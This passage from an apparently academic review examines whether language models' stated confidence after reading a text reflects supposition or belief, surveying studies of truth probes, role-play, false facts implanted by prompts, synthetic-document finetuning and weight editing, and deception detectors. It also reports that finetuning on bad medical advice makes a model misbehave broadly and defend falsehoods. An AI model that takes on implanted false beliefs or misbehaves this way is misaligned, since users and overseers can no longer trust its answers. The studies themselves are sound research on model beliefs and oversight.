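The training target is P(X | E) whether E is a supposition or someone's claim. A model that fully met this target would report the same probability of repayment to the lender after "suppose that revenue was €412 million" as after "the company believes it will repay because revenue was €412 million". That probability would be correct as suppositional confidence but not as overall confidence. This prediction is an inference from the training target, which Atwell and colleagues chose to reduce sycophancy.

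Kim and colleagues asked for the probability that a guess is correct "based on the given evidence", a phrase that can be read in more than one way. The next table gives the average stated confidence on science questions, with the share of correct answers in brackets. Each figure comes from about 200 questions.

| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% (73.0%) | 93.0% (65.0%) |
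| Supports the right answer | 98.6% (91.5%) | 98.3% (86.0%) |
| Reaches the right answer by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% (88.0%) | 85.1% (88.5%) |
| Replaces the supporting sentences with false ones | 87.5% (67.5%) | 77.1% (62.0%) |
| Belongs to a different question | 86.1% (70.0%) | 55.4% (66.0%) |

The last row is the most informative. A text about something else gives no reason to change one's mind, so suppositional and overall confidence should both stay near their levels without any text. Gemini's accuracy did stay the same, but its confidence fell from 93% to 55%. If the number measured only how well the text supports the answer, it should have fallen close to zero, because the text doesn't contain the answer. The number may be a mixture of whether the answer is right and whether the text supports it. The words "based on the given evidence" encourage this.

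False sentences also lowered the models' confidence below its level with no text. A model that reported its confidence supposing the text was true would stay confident as long as the text pointed clearly to some answer. The drop therefore suggests that the models' own knowledge counted against the text, although some of the false sentences may not have pointed to any answer.

On arithmetic problems, worked solutions with false steps raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% but lowered Gemini's from 99% to 55%. GPT-3.5 got only 2% of the answers right after seeing these solutions. It had solved only 8% of the problems without help, so it had little knowledge to check them against. Its 93% confidence doesn't show whether it believed the false solutions or merely supposed they were true, because a reader would be equally confident in either case.

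### Whether wording and source matter in the right way

Overall confidence should depend on how reliable a source is, and not on wording that has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Kim and colleagues' comparison of sources partly supports reading models' stated probabilities as overall confidence. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average confidence was 98.1% with texts from reputable sources and 82.2% with texts from anonymous posts or individuals, while its accuracy was almost the same (86.5% and 85.5%).

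Overall confidence should drop here, but not by this much. Gemini's confidence was 93% with no text, and a weak source that agrees with an answer shouldn't push confidence in it below that level. The number again looks partly like a grade for the evidence. Confidence was also higher with specific texts (97.6%) than with general ones (94.4%), even though accuracy was lower (79.5% against 87%). Gemini's token confidence was 94.4% for reputable sources and 95.5% for weak ones, so a user couldn't have used that score to judge the source.

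Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied wording more systematically. They replaced each of 3,458 facts with a falsehood, such as "The capital of France is London", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. These include "Suppose London is the capital of France", "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London" and "I've heard that London is the capital of France".

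Eighteen open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters then answered two yes-or-no questions, whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. A model counted as following the text if it answered yes for London and no for Paris. Du and colleagues used only facts that the model got right without such text in the prompt.

The question "Is London the capital of France?" has two acceptable answers after "Suppose London is the capital of France", yes within the supposition and no outside it. If a model otherwise answers the question correctly, "I've heard that London is the capital of France" gives it no good reason to switch to yes. A model that distinguished supposing from learning could therefore answer yes after the supposition and no after the hearsay without being inconsistent.

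Across the 18 models, appeals to authority ranked significantly higher than they would in a random order, and weak claims such as "The capital of France might be London" ranked lower, as overall confidence would require. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and emotional appeals such as "Just accept the goddamn truth" also ranked higher, though neither offers evidence, so models don't respond only to reliability. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed the text less often, while Qwen3 models followed it often at every size.

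Du and colleagues don't list suppositions among the especially effective or ineffective forms. This doesn't show that models treat a supposition like a plain statement, because the test compares each form with a random ranking, not with the plain statement. Yes-or-no answers also hide most changes in confidence. A model that went from 99% to 60% sure of Paris could give the same two answers.

Merely mentioning a claim in the prompt may also raise a model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose that this happens when the model knows little about the subject, and they call such models *suggestible*. In their illustration, a model with no information about someone called Kang Ji-hwan gives 60% to a birth year of 1980 in one prompt and 60% to 1990 in another. Both years can't be right, so coherent probabilities would add up to at most 100%.

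To test the idea, they showed Qwen3-8B several rival answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time, and asked whether each answer was correct. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The total confidence across rival answers tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly, as one would expect if ignorance makes a model suggestible.

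This evidence is indirect because it doesn't compare confidence in a claim with and without a mention of it, and because a general tendency to say yes on hard questions would produce similar totals. The paper's method, DiNCo, corrects for the excess by dividing confidence in an answer by the total confidence in that answer and its rivals, which turns each 60% in the example into 50%. It then averages the result with how often the model gives that answer when asked repeatedly.

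Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that the effect may not be strictly irrational, because a claim's presence in a prompt is itself information. Hutchison likewise distinguishes a fact from how one learns it. If models are suggestible, a document that denies the €412 million figure could raise their confidence in it, although it should lower it.

### A matched test of supposing and learning

None of these studies compares the probability a model states after "suppose E" with the probability it states after "this document says E" while keeping the question and everything else the same. Du and colleagues come closest in their wording but record only yes-or-no answers, while Atwell and colleagues add an opinion when they change the wording. A direct test would use both wordings and vary the reliability of the source.

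For example, the prompts could describe an invented company that has a 50% chance of having lost its largest customer last year (E). If it lost the customer, there is a 90% chance that its revenue fell (A), and otherwise there is a 20% chance. A trade newsletter always reports whether such companies have lost their largest customer, and it is right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, depending on the prompt. Every prompt gives this background and ends by asking how likely it is that revenue fell. The mixture formula gives the figures in the table, with r equal to the newsletter's accuracy.

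| What the prompt adds | Newsletter right 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the closed-book control) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "Suppose that the company lost its largest customer." | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "The newsletter says that the company lost its largest customer. Allow for the chance that it is wrong." | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| "The newsletter says that the company lost its largest customer." | ? | ? | ? |

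The last prompt resembles an ordinary request that comes with a document. The model is reporting suppositional confidence if it gives 0.90 whatever the newsletter's record, and overall confidence if its numbers rise from 0.62 to 0.87 as that record improves. Numbers near 0.55 would mean the newsletter's report had no effect. Numbers near zero would suggest that the model is reporting textual support, because the newsletter doesn't mention revenue.

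The second and third prompts check whether the model can give each kind of number on request. A model that gives 0.90 even when told to allow for error isn't making the distinction, so its answer to the last prompt would not show a choice between the readings. A number well below 0.90 after "suppose" would resemble the result of Zhao and colleagues' election experiment, in which supposing moved people's estimates less than learning did.

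The reliability figure has to vary because a single value might not distinguish the two readings. When the newsletter is right 95% of the time, the readings predict 87% and 90%, and a model that rounds its answers might write 90% under either one. At 60%, they predict 62% and 90%, which are easy to tell apart.

The earlier studies suggest two further precautions. Every prompt, including the closed-book control, should ask about the same stated claim, so that any effect of mentioning the claim is the same throughout. This also prevents the model from choosing a different answer when the text changes, as it could in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The newsletter should give no opinion about revenue, since an opinion would bring back the difficulty in Atwell and colleagues' prompts.

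Each prompt needs its own conversation, because a model that saw "suppose" and "the newsletter says" together could work out what the researcher was comparing. Models often give inconsistent probabilities across separate conversations, so the test would need to compare averages over many companies. Researchers should also run the test with and without written reasoning. A model might report overall confidence when it can reason about the newsletter's record before answering, and suppositional confidence when it must answer immediately.

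Invented companies keep the model's own knowledge out of the answer, but they make the prompts look like exam questions, and people normally suppose the premises of an exam question. A second set of prompts should therefore use real but obscure companies and real documents. Researchers cannot set the 90% and 20% for a real company, so they would have to ask the model for those probabilities in separate conversations. They could then check whether its confidence after reading the document rises with the source's record. A model might report suppositional confidence for invented companies, because those prompts resemble an exercise, and overall confidence for real ones.

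## Whether a model's internal states take the passage as true

The evidence so far comes from what models write. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token in producing its answer. If a model believes a passage, its activations for the passage's claims might resemble those for facts it learned in training, whereas they might look different if it is only supposing that the passage is true.

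### What a truth probe measures

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. To build a *truth probe*, researchers run the model on hundreds of sentences they have labelled true or false and record a point for each sentence, often at its last token. They then look for a direction that leads from the points for false sentences to the points for true ones.

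The simplest method subtracts the average false point from the average true point. If each token had only two numbers, the true sentences might average (2, 5) and the false ones (2, 1). The difference is (0, 4), so only the second number matters. The probe would classify a new sentence at (7, 4) as true because its second number is above 3, the midpoint between 1 and 5. A standard formula turns this position into a score between 0 and 1, which some researchers interpret as the model's degree of belief in the sentence.

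That interpretation is risky, because a probe picks up anything that separates the two sets of sentences. For example, people tend to repeat true sentences more often, so a probe could be measuring familiarity. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that such directions are reliable mainly when a model must recall a fact, and that they fail when it must compute and store intermediate results. A probe might therefore be more accurate on "revenue was €412 million" than on "revenue rose by 7%", if the model has to calculate the rise.

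### Taking an assertion at face value

When a premise precedes a conclusion, a model could treat the premise as true because the text asserts it, or ignore the assertion and use its own estimate of whether the premise is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested which happens by marking a premise as correct or incorrect and using a probe to score the conclusion after it.

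In one of their examples, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the conclusion is that "December" is the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the conclusion a score of 0.50 on its own and 0.80 after the prompt labels the premise correct. If the prompt instead labels the premise incorrect, a model that relies on the text should score the conclusion no higher than 0.50, because it has lost its support. A model that relies on its own knowledge should still score it 0.80, because New York is in the northern hemisphere regardless of the label.

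Schouten and colleagues measure departures from these two patterns with two opposing error scores, both expressed as multiples of the original rise. E3 is how much a denied premise still raises the conclusion's score, which is an error if the model is supposed to go by the text. E4 is the gap between the conclusion's scores after the affirmed and denied premises, which is an error if the model is supposed to go by its own estimate. The figures here are invented.

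| Conclusion's score after the denied premise | E3 | E4 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1.33 | Goes by the text |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 | In between |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | Goes by its own estimate |

The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned OLMo was more prone to E4 errors than the untuned version. Its scores also depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise, so instruction tuning seems to make a model more likely to treat earlier statements as true, even when they contradict its own estimate.

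A low E4 is harder to interpret. In a second dataset, the premise described a picture the model could not see, so the model had no estimate of its own to use. With one of the probes on the smaller Llama, conclusions that the description supported had an average score of 0.51 on their own, 0.90 after an affirmed description and 0.81 after a denied one. A denied description may be wrong in just one detail, which would leave some support for the conclusion. Merely mentioning the description may also have raised the score.

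When Schouten and colleagues trained a probe on sentences without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed its scores for the smaller Llama about as much as the real premise did. When they trained the probes on sentences with premises, the effect of irrelevant text fell to between about 40% and 80% of the real premise's effect.

The probes' directions play some part in how a model draws conclusions. In the larger Llama, shifting the activations for affirmed premises towards the "false" side lowered the scores of conclusions that the premises supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores of conclusions that they contradicted.

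These experiments can show that a model relies on the text, but not whether it believes the text, because a model that only supposed the premise would produce the same E3 and E4.

### Longer contexts, conversations and role-play

Later work used newer and mostly larger models. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how a passage changes the direction in a model's internal states that separates true from false completions of a statement. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the directions with and without a passage were almost at right angles in the early layers. They came closer together in the middle layers but never coincided. Passages that contradicted a model's knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the models the angle for contradicting passages grew again in later layers. The models may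 still be processing the conflict in those layers, but the angle doesn't show whether they take the passage or their earlier knowledge as true.

A conversation can reverse a probe's scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions about matters such as basic science. They then used it to score possible answers at different points in a conversation. After a user declared an "opposite day" and the replies followed that rule for a few turns, the probe scored false answers as true and vice versa. The scores seemed to depend on which answer the conversation called for.

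Lampinen and colleagues then trained a probe to withstand the opposite-day instruction. Its scores still reversed during a conversation in which a model comes to claim consciousness, but only for questions about consciousness, while answers about basic science roughly kept their scores. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The researchers attribute this to role-play rather than changes in belief, which is plausible because beliefs would be unlikely to reverse at every turn.

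Framing made a large difference. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, clearly presented as fiction, hardly moved the scores. Of all these prompts, the story is the closest to an explicit supposition. So if a passage's claims do score as true, their presence in the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation, but the model may still be role-playing. Model size also mattered, with somewhat weaker changes in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight ones in a 4-billion-parameter version.

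Role-play does not always move a probe this far. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They used a probe to score claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". With a prompt alone, the model identified itself as the character every time, but the probe's scores for these claims stayed close to those for other falsehoods.

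They also trained models further and placed the results on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. Training on 300 answers in character raised the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, and a more thorough character training raised them by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave far beyond medicine, produced the largest change, raising falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

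Gemma's reversals and Llama's stability may come from what the prompts contained. The conversations contained arguments for the claims the probe later scored, while the character prompts described a person's identity, era and style. A passage is more like the conversations in this respect, because it asserts the claim directly.

A probe may also track the answer that a model keeps giving. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and left it unchanged while users replied. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. This pattern did not replicate on new questions in four other models.

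*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) suggests why a mark of belief might be hard to find in the passage itself. In one example prompt, Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. Models with about 7 billion parameters stored the colour in one small part of their activations. Copying that part from a prompt with another colour changed answers about Anna's belief and about the real cup by nearly the same amount. A different part, active at the question, determined whether the model gave the colour Anna believed or the real one.

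Steele and Wen (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, report the same arrangement for paintings, memories and hypotheticals. If documents work this way too, the model stores "€412 million" without marking it as believed or supposed, and determines which it is only when asked a question. The same activations could then produce different answers to "What does the report give as revenue?" and "What was revenue?" Neither study tests this with a document.

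### Facts in a prompt and facts in the weights

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combined probes with tests of behaviour to measure how deeply a model takes in a false fact. They gave 24 such facts to Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- in a prompt, using the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible
- through *synthetic document finetuning*, which trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages
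- through *mechanistic editing*, which changes selected parameters directly

The facts ranged from events after the model's training data ended to claims that contradict basic science. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applied this fact to distantly related tasks, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. To test whether the model kept treating a fact as true when challenged, they told it to answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.

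| Test | Fact in the prompt | Fact trained in through documents | Fact edited into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses it in distant reasoning | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly not |
| It survives challenge | Often not | Yes, except for some of the least plausible facts | Mostly not |
| An ordinary truth probe classes it as true | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly not |
| A stricter probe can't tell it from real knowledge | No | Only for the most plausible facts | No |

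More reasoning had little effect on whether the model kept the trained-in facts. Qwen3-32B, which can write out its thoughts before answering, kept them through as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning, even when told to look for contradictions.

The stricter probe could learn any difference between implanted and genuine facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and included them in the probe's training, always testing it on a fact left out of that training. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all the implanted ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

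They warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the invented documents also contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text. They also broke one stricter probe into components and found that some of these responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts the way it represents hypotheticals. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding supposition in a model's activations, but it rests on an analysis of a single probe.

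The results on prompted facts are the most relevant to passages. The model reasoned from these facts and an ordinary probe classified them as true, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. A model that supposed the facts without believing them would produce this pattern. The probe's result doesn't count against that explanation, because Gemma's scores on opposite day show that a probe can follow the answer a prompt calls for.

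Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, examined prompted facts more directly, placing a false sentence in a labelled slot at the start of the prompt. When an ordinary Qwen3-8B went along with the sentence, it almost always named the prompt as its source. That alone doesn't show disbelief, because a person who believed a revenue figure they had read in an annual report might also cite the report.

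Their second measure, the *Jacobian lens*, is more informative. It translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they make more likely. When the prompt contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. This seems to conflict with the ordinary probe's result for prompted facts, but this study used a different instrument, a much smaller model, and a bare sentence instead of a text carefully written to persuade. Either result might change under the other study's conditions.

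Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in the slot, so that it would learn to believe whatever appeared there. On new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training facts. The words for falsity also fell to about their level for true statements. But under repeated push-back, the model gave up these facts more readily than facts that had their own training run. After similar training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen used the prompted facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers used them without citing the prompt.

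Most of these facts contradicted something the model had learned in training. The lender's report is different, because the model probably has no prior estimate of the company's revenue. The closest match is the group of facts about events after training. Even the specially trained models kept attributing those facts to the prompt more often than models with a training run for the fact did. They may have been treating the fact as a claim in the prompt, or as recent news with a known source.

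### Whether neighbouring facts support a belief

How easily a passage overrides what a model has learned depends partly on how much else the model has learned about the subject. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as a former vice-president of the International Mathematical Union until other AI agents in the prompt agreed on somebody else.

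Xu and colleagues propose testing a model on facts related to its answer, such as other events in Viana's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but answers three related questions correctly 90%, 80% and 40% of the time, its score is the cube root of 0.288, or about 0.66. Repeating only the main question would give a score of 1.

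The next table compares the best-supported 35% of facts with the worst-supported 35% when other agents in the prompt interfered. The model had answered all of these questions with perfect consistency before the interference, so each figure is a drop from 100%, in percentage points.

| Model | Best-supported facts | Worst-supported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
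| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Support from neighbouring facts therefore helps, but even well-supported answers often gave way.

After reading that a company's revenue was €412 million, a model might revise its estimates of the company's tax bill and the size of its workforce. It would revise them in the same way if it only supposed the figure was true, so the revisions could show how fully the model has taken in the passage but not whether it believes it.

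### How far surviving scrutiny separates believing from supposing

Slocum and colleagues take a model's abandoning a claim when challenged as a sign that it never really believed the claim. But a challenger can either give evidence against the claim or ask the model to set the prompt aside and give its own view. Evidence should make a model less confident in a claim it believes, but being asked for its own view should not. The opposite should hold for a claim the model is only supposing.

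| | Evidence against the passage | A request to set the passage's assumptions aside |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the passage | Confidence falls | No change |
| Supposing the passage | No change while the supposition lasts | Confidence returns to the model's own estimate |

In the annual report example, confidence in the revenue figure is 0.95 if the report is accurate and 0.10 if it is not. If an auditor's objections lower the probability that the report is accurate from 0.8 to 0.3, overall confidence in the revenue figure should fall from 0.78 to about 0.36 (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10). Suppositional confidence, which assumes the report is accurate, stays at 0.95. A model that stayed at 95% throughout a debate about the report's accuracy might therefore be supposing that the report is accurate rather than believing it especially firmly.

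The challenges in *Believe It or Not* both give the model evidence and ask it to step outside a supposition. One instruction, for example, says that the model's training included something false and asks for an answer based on "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". When the model abandoned the facts supplied in the prompt, it may have stopped supposing them, or it may have believed them weakly and given them up because of the evidence. Either way, the prompt had not erased the model's earlier knowledge, because the model could return to it.

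Models also give up claims that they have good reason to believe. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged statements with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama trained to answer in character defended 65% of the true statements that its character would have accepted, and 14% of the falsehoods. After training on bad medical advice, it defended 56% of falsehoods and 35% of ordinary truths. If defending a claim measured belief directly, that model would believe its falsehoods more firmly than the truths. Probe scores predicted defence only weakly. In the historical characters, the defence rate rose from about 7% for claims with low scores to 27% for those with high scores.

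Whether a model keeps its answer when challenged is therefore better evidence of how firmly training has fixed the answer than of whether the model believes it. To separate believing from supposing, researchers could add each of the two kinds of challenge separately to the matched test, which compares telling a model to "suppose" a claim with giving it the claim in a document. They would also need to challenge facts the model knows well, to see how often it changes its answer for no good reason.

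A model may keep supposing even when asked plainly for its own view. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so "tell me what you really think" could prompt them to play another one. The paper attributes a belief to a system to the extent that the belief helps predict its behaviour. By that standard, the test is whether the model goes on using €412 million when it assesses the loan.

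## Whether a stated number reports a belief at all

To ask whether a model's 95% reports a supposition or a belief is to assume that it reports a credence of some kind. A sceptic can challenge this assumption in four steps:

1. Suppositional and overall confidence are both credences, so a number can report one of them only if the model has credences.
2. It is unclear whether language models have credences.
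3. Even if they do, nobody has shown that the numbers they write match them.
4. Experiments suggest that the numbers match something else, namely how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

Step 1 is right about what a number can report but wrong about what a user can do with it. In the earlier count of 100 annual reports, 95% of the answers were right among the accurate reports. A lookup table that printed "95%" would have matched that share without believing anything. A number can therefore behave like suppositional confidence even if the model has no credences, and the lender would still need to know that the number behaves this way. The other three steps need more examination.

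### Whether models have credences

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that researchers who call a model 75% confident generally mean the word "confident" literally. They argue that it isn't shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers also discuss a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which isn't a claim about tokens. They also argue that it isn't shorthand for any well-calibrated number, because researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

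Economists often treat credences as a summary of someone's choices, so that anyone who chooses consistently enough has them. Keeling and Street think researchers mean something stronger, a state inside the model that helps cause its behaviour, as credences do in people. They set aside models' own reports as evidence, because models learn to imitate people who make such reports. They give more weight to the argument that credences best explain some of what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated environment and then describing it. But statistical patterns in language might explain this too. Truth probes show that a model's activations contain information about which statements are true, but a probe could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to match the facts. Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence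 is inconclusive.

Another doubt is about what makes a state a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a false belief is defective, whereas someone who imagines being a head chef makes no mistake if they aren't one. Training on text alone rewards a model for predicting the text, whether or not the text is true. Even if the model builds an internal picture of the world, that picture serves its purpose if it helps prediction. They therefore deny that such training generally produces beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because the purpose of the internal states then includes being true. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward answers they think are true, which may not be close enough to rewarding truth.

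A false supposition, like a false imagining, is not defective. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant rewards truthful answers, but it also rewards following instructions such as "answer from the document below". When a model answers faithfully from a false document, its states are doing what that part of the training rewarded. Hofweber and colleagues don't discuss passages, but on their account a model might believe what it says in its own voice and only suppose what it takes from a passage.

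Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are less worried that models are trained to predict text. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people form true beliefs, and a model could likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. They propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The right-hand column is an addition to their account.

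| Condition | What it requires | Could a supposition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Not if the passage is false |
| Coherence | It stays consistent when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with others | Yes |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Yes |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Yes, within the exercise |

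No condition is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences containing "not", so the probes were accurate on common facts without being coherent. Coherence alone is also too weak, because "true in a certain imagined world" is a coherent property and is roughly what a supposition represents.

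In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. This definition leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. A system that quasi-believes revenue was €412 million would use that figure to work out the profit margin and assess the loan. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, not to the trained model. A conversation that contains the annual report could therefore involve a quasi-belief about revenue that other conversations with the same model lack.

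This removes step 2 of the sceptic's argument, since we can ask about a model's quasi-credences whether or not it has real ones. The original question remains, because a model can also behave like someone who is merely supposing. We still need evidence about whether the model relies on the number outside the exercise to tell quasi-believing from quasi-supposing.

### Measuring a credence

If models do have credences, the simplest way to learn one is to ask. But Keeling and Street object that a model picks its words partly at random, so whether it says "95%" or another number is a matter of chance. Asking 100 times and looking at the spread deals with the chance element, but the spread depends on *temperature*, a setting chosen by the user that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at a temperature of 1, it will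 say "yes" in about 94% of trials at 0.5 and 67% at 2. A credence shouldn't depend on a setting outside the model. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1, typically the value used in training, may be a natural choice, but they still see no explanation of why the spread of answers should reveal a credence.

Hofweber and colleagues instead define a credence from the probabilities of the model's possible replies. One asks, "Is it the case that revenue was €412 million?" and adds up the probabilities of every way of saying yes, then of every way of saying no. The credence is

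assent / (assent + dissent).

If assenting replies have a total probability of 0.60, dissenting replies 0.15, and evasions the remaining 0.25, the credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it. They argue that replies such as "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim, and they see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose. They regard "I am quite sure" as a comment on the model's own state, which ought to match its credence but isn't part of it. A written "95%" seems to be a comment of the same kind. If so, it can misreport the model's credence, and one can check it against the ratio. Hofweber and colleagues' definition covers only what they call revealed belief, and they say it fails for a model that can lie.

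They also ask whether a model's credences ought to be coherent. A model trained only on text that contradicts itself has no reason to avoid a credence above 0.5 in both a claim and its denial. For a model trained to be truthful, they apply an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has credences of 0.7 that a company made a profit and 0.6 that it didn't, and inaccuracy is the sum of each credence's squared distance from the truth (1 or 0). The coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 would be less inaccurate whether or not the company made a profit.

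| Credences in profit and no profit | Inaccuracy if there was a profit | Inaccuracy if there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Joyce proved that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every case. So a system that aims at truth should be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues do not apply the rule for learning, because they find it unclear what counts as evidence for a model that can't perceive anything. But people learn much from what others tell them, and a passage could be evidence for a model too. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on what a prompt contains.

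Keeling and Street's remaining objection is that rewording a question changes the probabilities of the replies. Kim and Kang show how large such effects can be, although they measured the probability of the answer itself, not the probability of "yes". In the experiment mentioned earlier, changing only the prompt raised average token confidence from 0.149 to 0.732. The new prompt contained no evidence that the answers were right, so a credence should have stayed the same.

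The ranking of the answers changed too, so the two figures do not simply express one credence on different scales. The average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the change in how token confidence compared with stated confidence came from the instruction, and it appeared even when the prompt asked only for a short guess. This is probably because models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a two-word reply improbable however sure the model is. Token confidence therefore depends on the kind of reply the prompt elicits as well as on whether the answer is likely to be right.

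Stated confidence also depended on things it shouldn't. When Kim and Kang put an answer into the prompt and let the model write only the probability, the stated probability changed with how a correct answer was written. It barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it was higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given. These results support step 3 against both measures, at least for the small open models in the main experiment. They show that neither number can be taken as a credence without further checks, but not that the models lack credences.

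### Answering first and committing later

The strongest evidence for step 4 comes from Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first phase of the experiment, a model answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence on a scale of ten labelled classes or from 0 to 100. The model is not told that a decision will follow. In the second phase, it sees its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user receives the answer, or abstains, in which case the user receives "I don't know".

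The confidence question is clearly about correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier study of abstention, also used a ten-class scale, and its prompt includes the words "how likely the answer above is to be correct". If a model's number is an estimate of correctness, it should predict whether the answer is right, and it should predict whether the model abstains largely because it predicts correctness.

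Kumaran tested four models that answered without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, Kumaran calculated token confidence from the probabilities of the option letters and calibrated it on separate questions. The table gives the ranges over the eight combinations of model and question set. The gap is the AUROC for predicting the decision minus the AUROC for predicting correctness.

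| | Stated confidence, ten classes | Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | Calibrated token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Gap | 0.05 to 0.26 | −0.05 to 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| Median gap | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out one combination in which the model rated nearly every answer 100. Stated confidence was a weak guide to correctness and usually a much better guide to what the model would do next. Token confidence showed no consistent gap of this kind. In four reasoning models tested on up to four question sets each, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. The gap also persisted when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the decision prompt.

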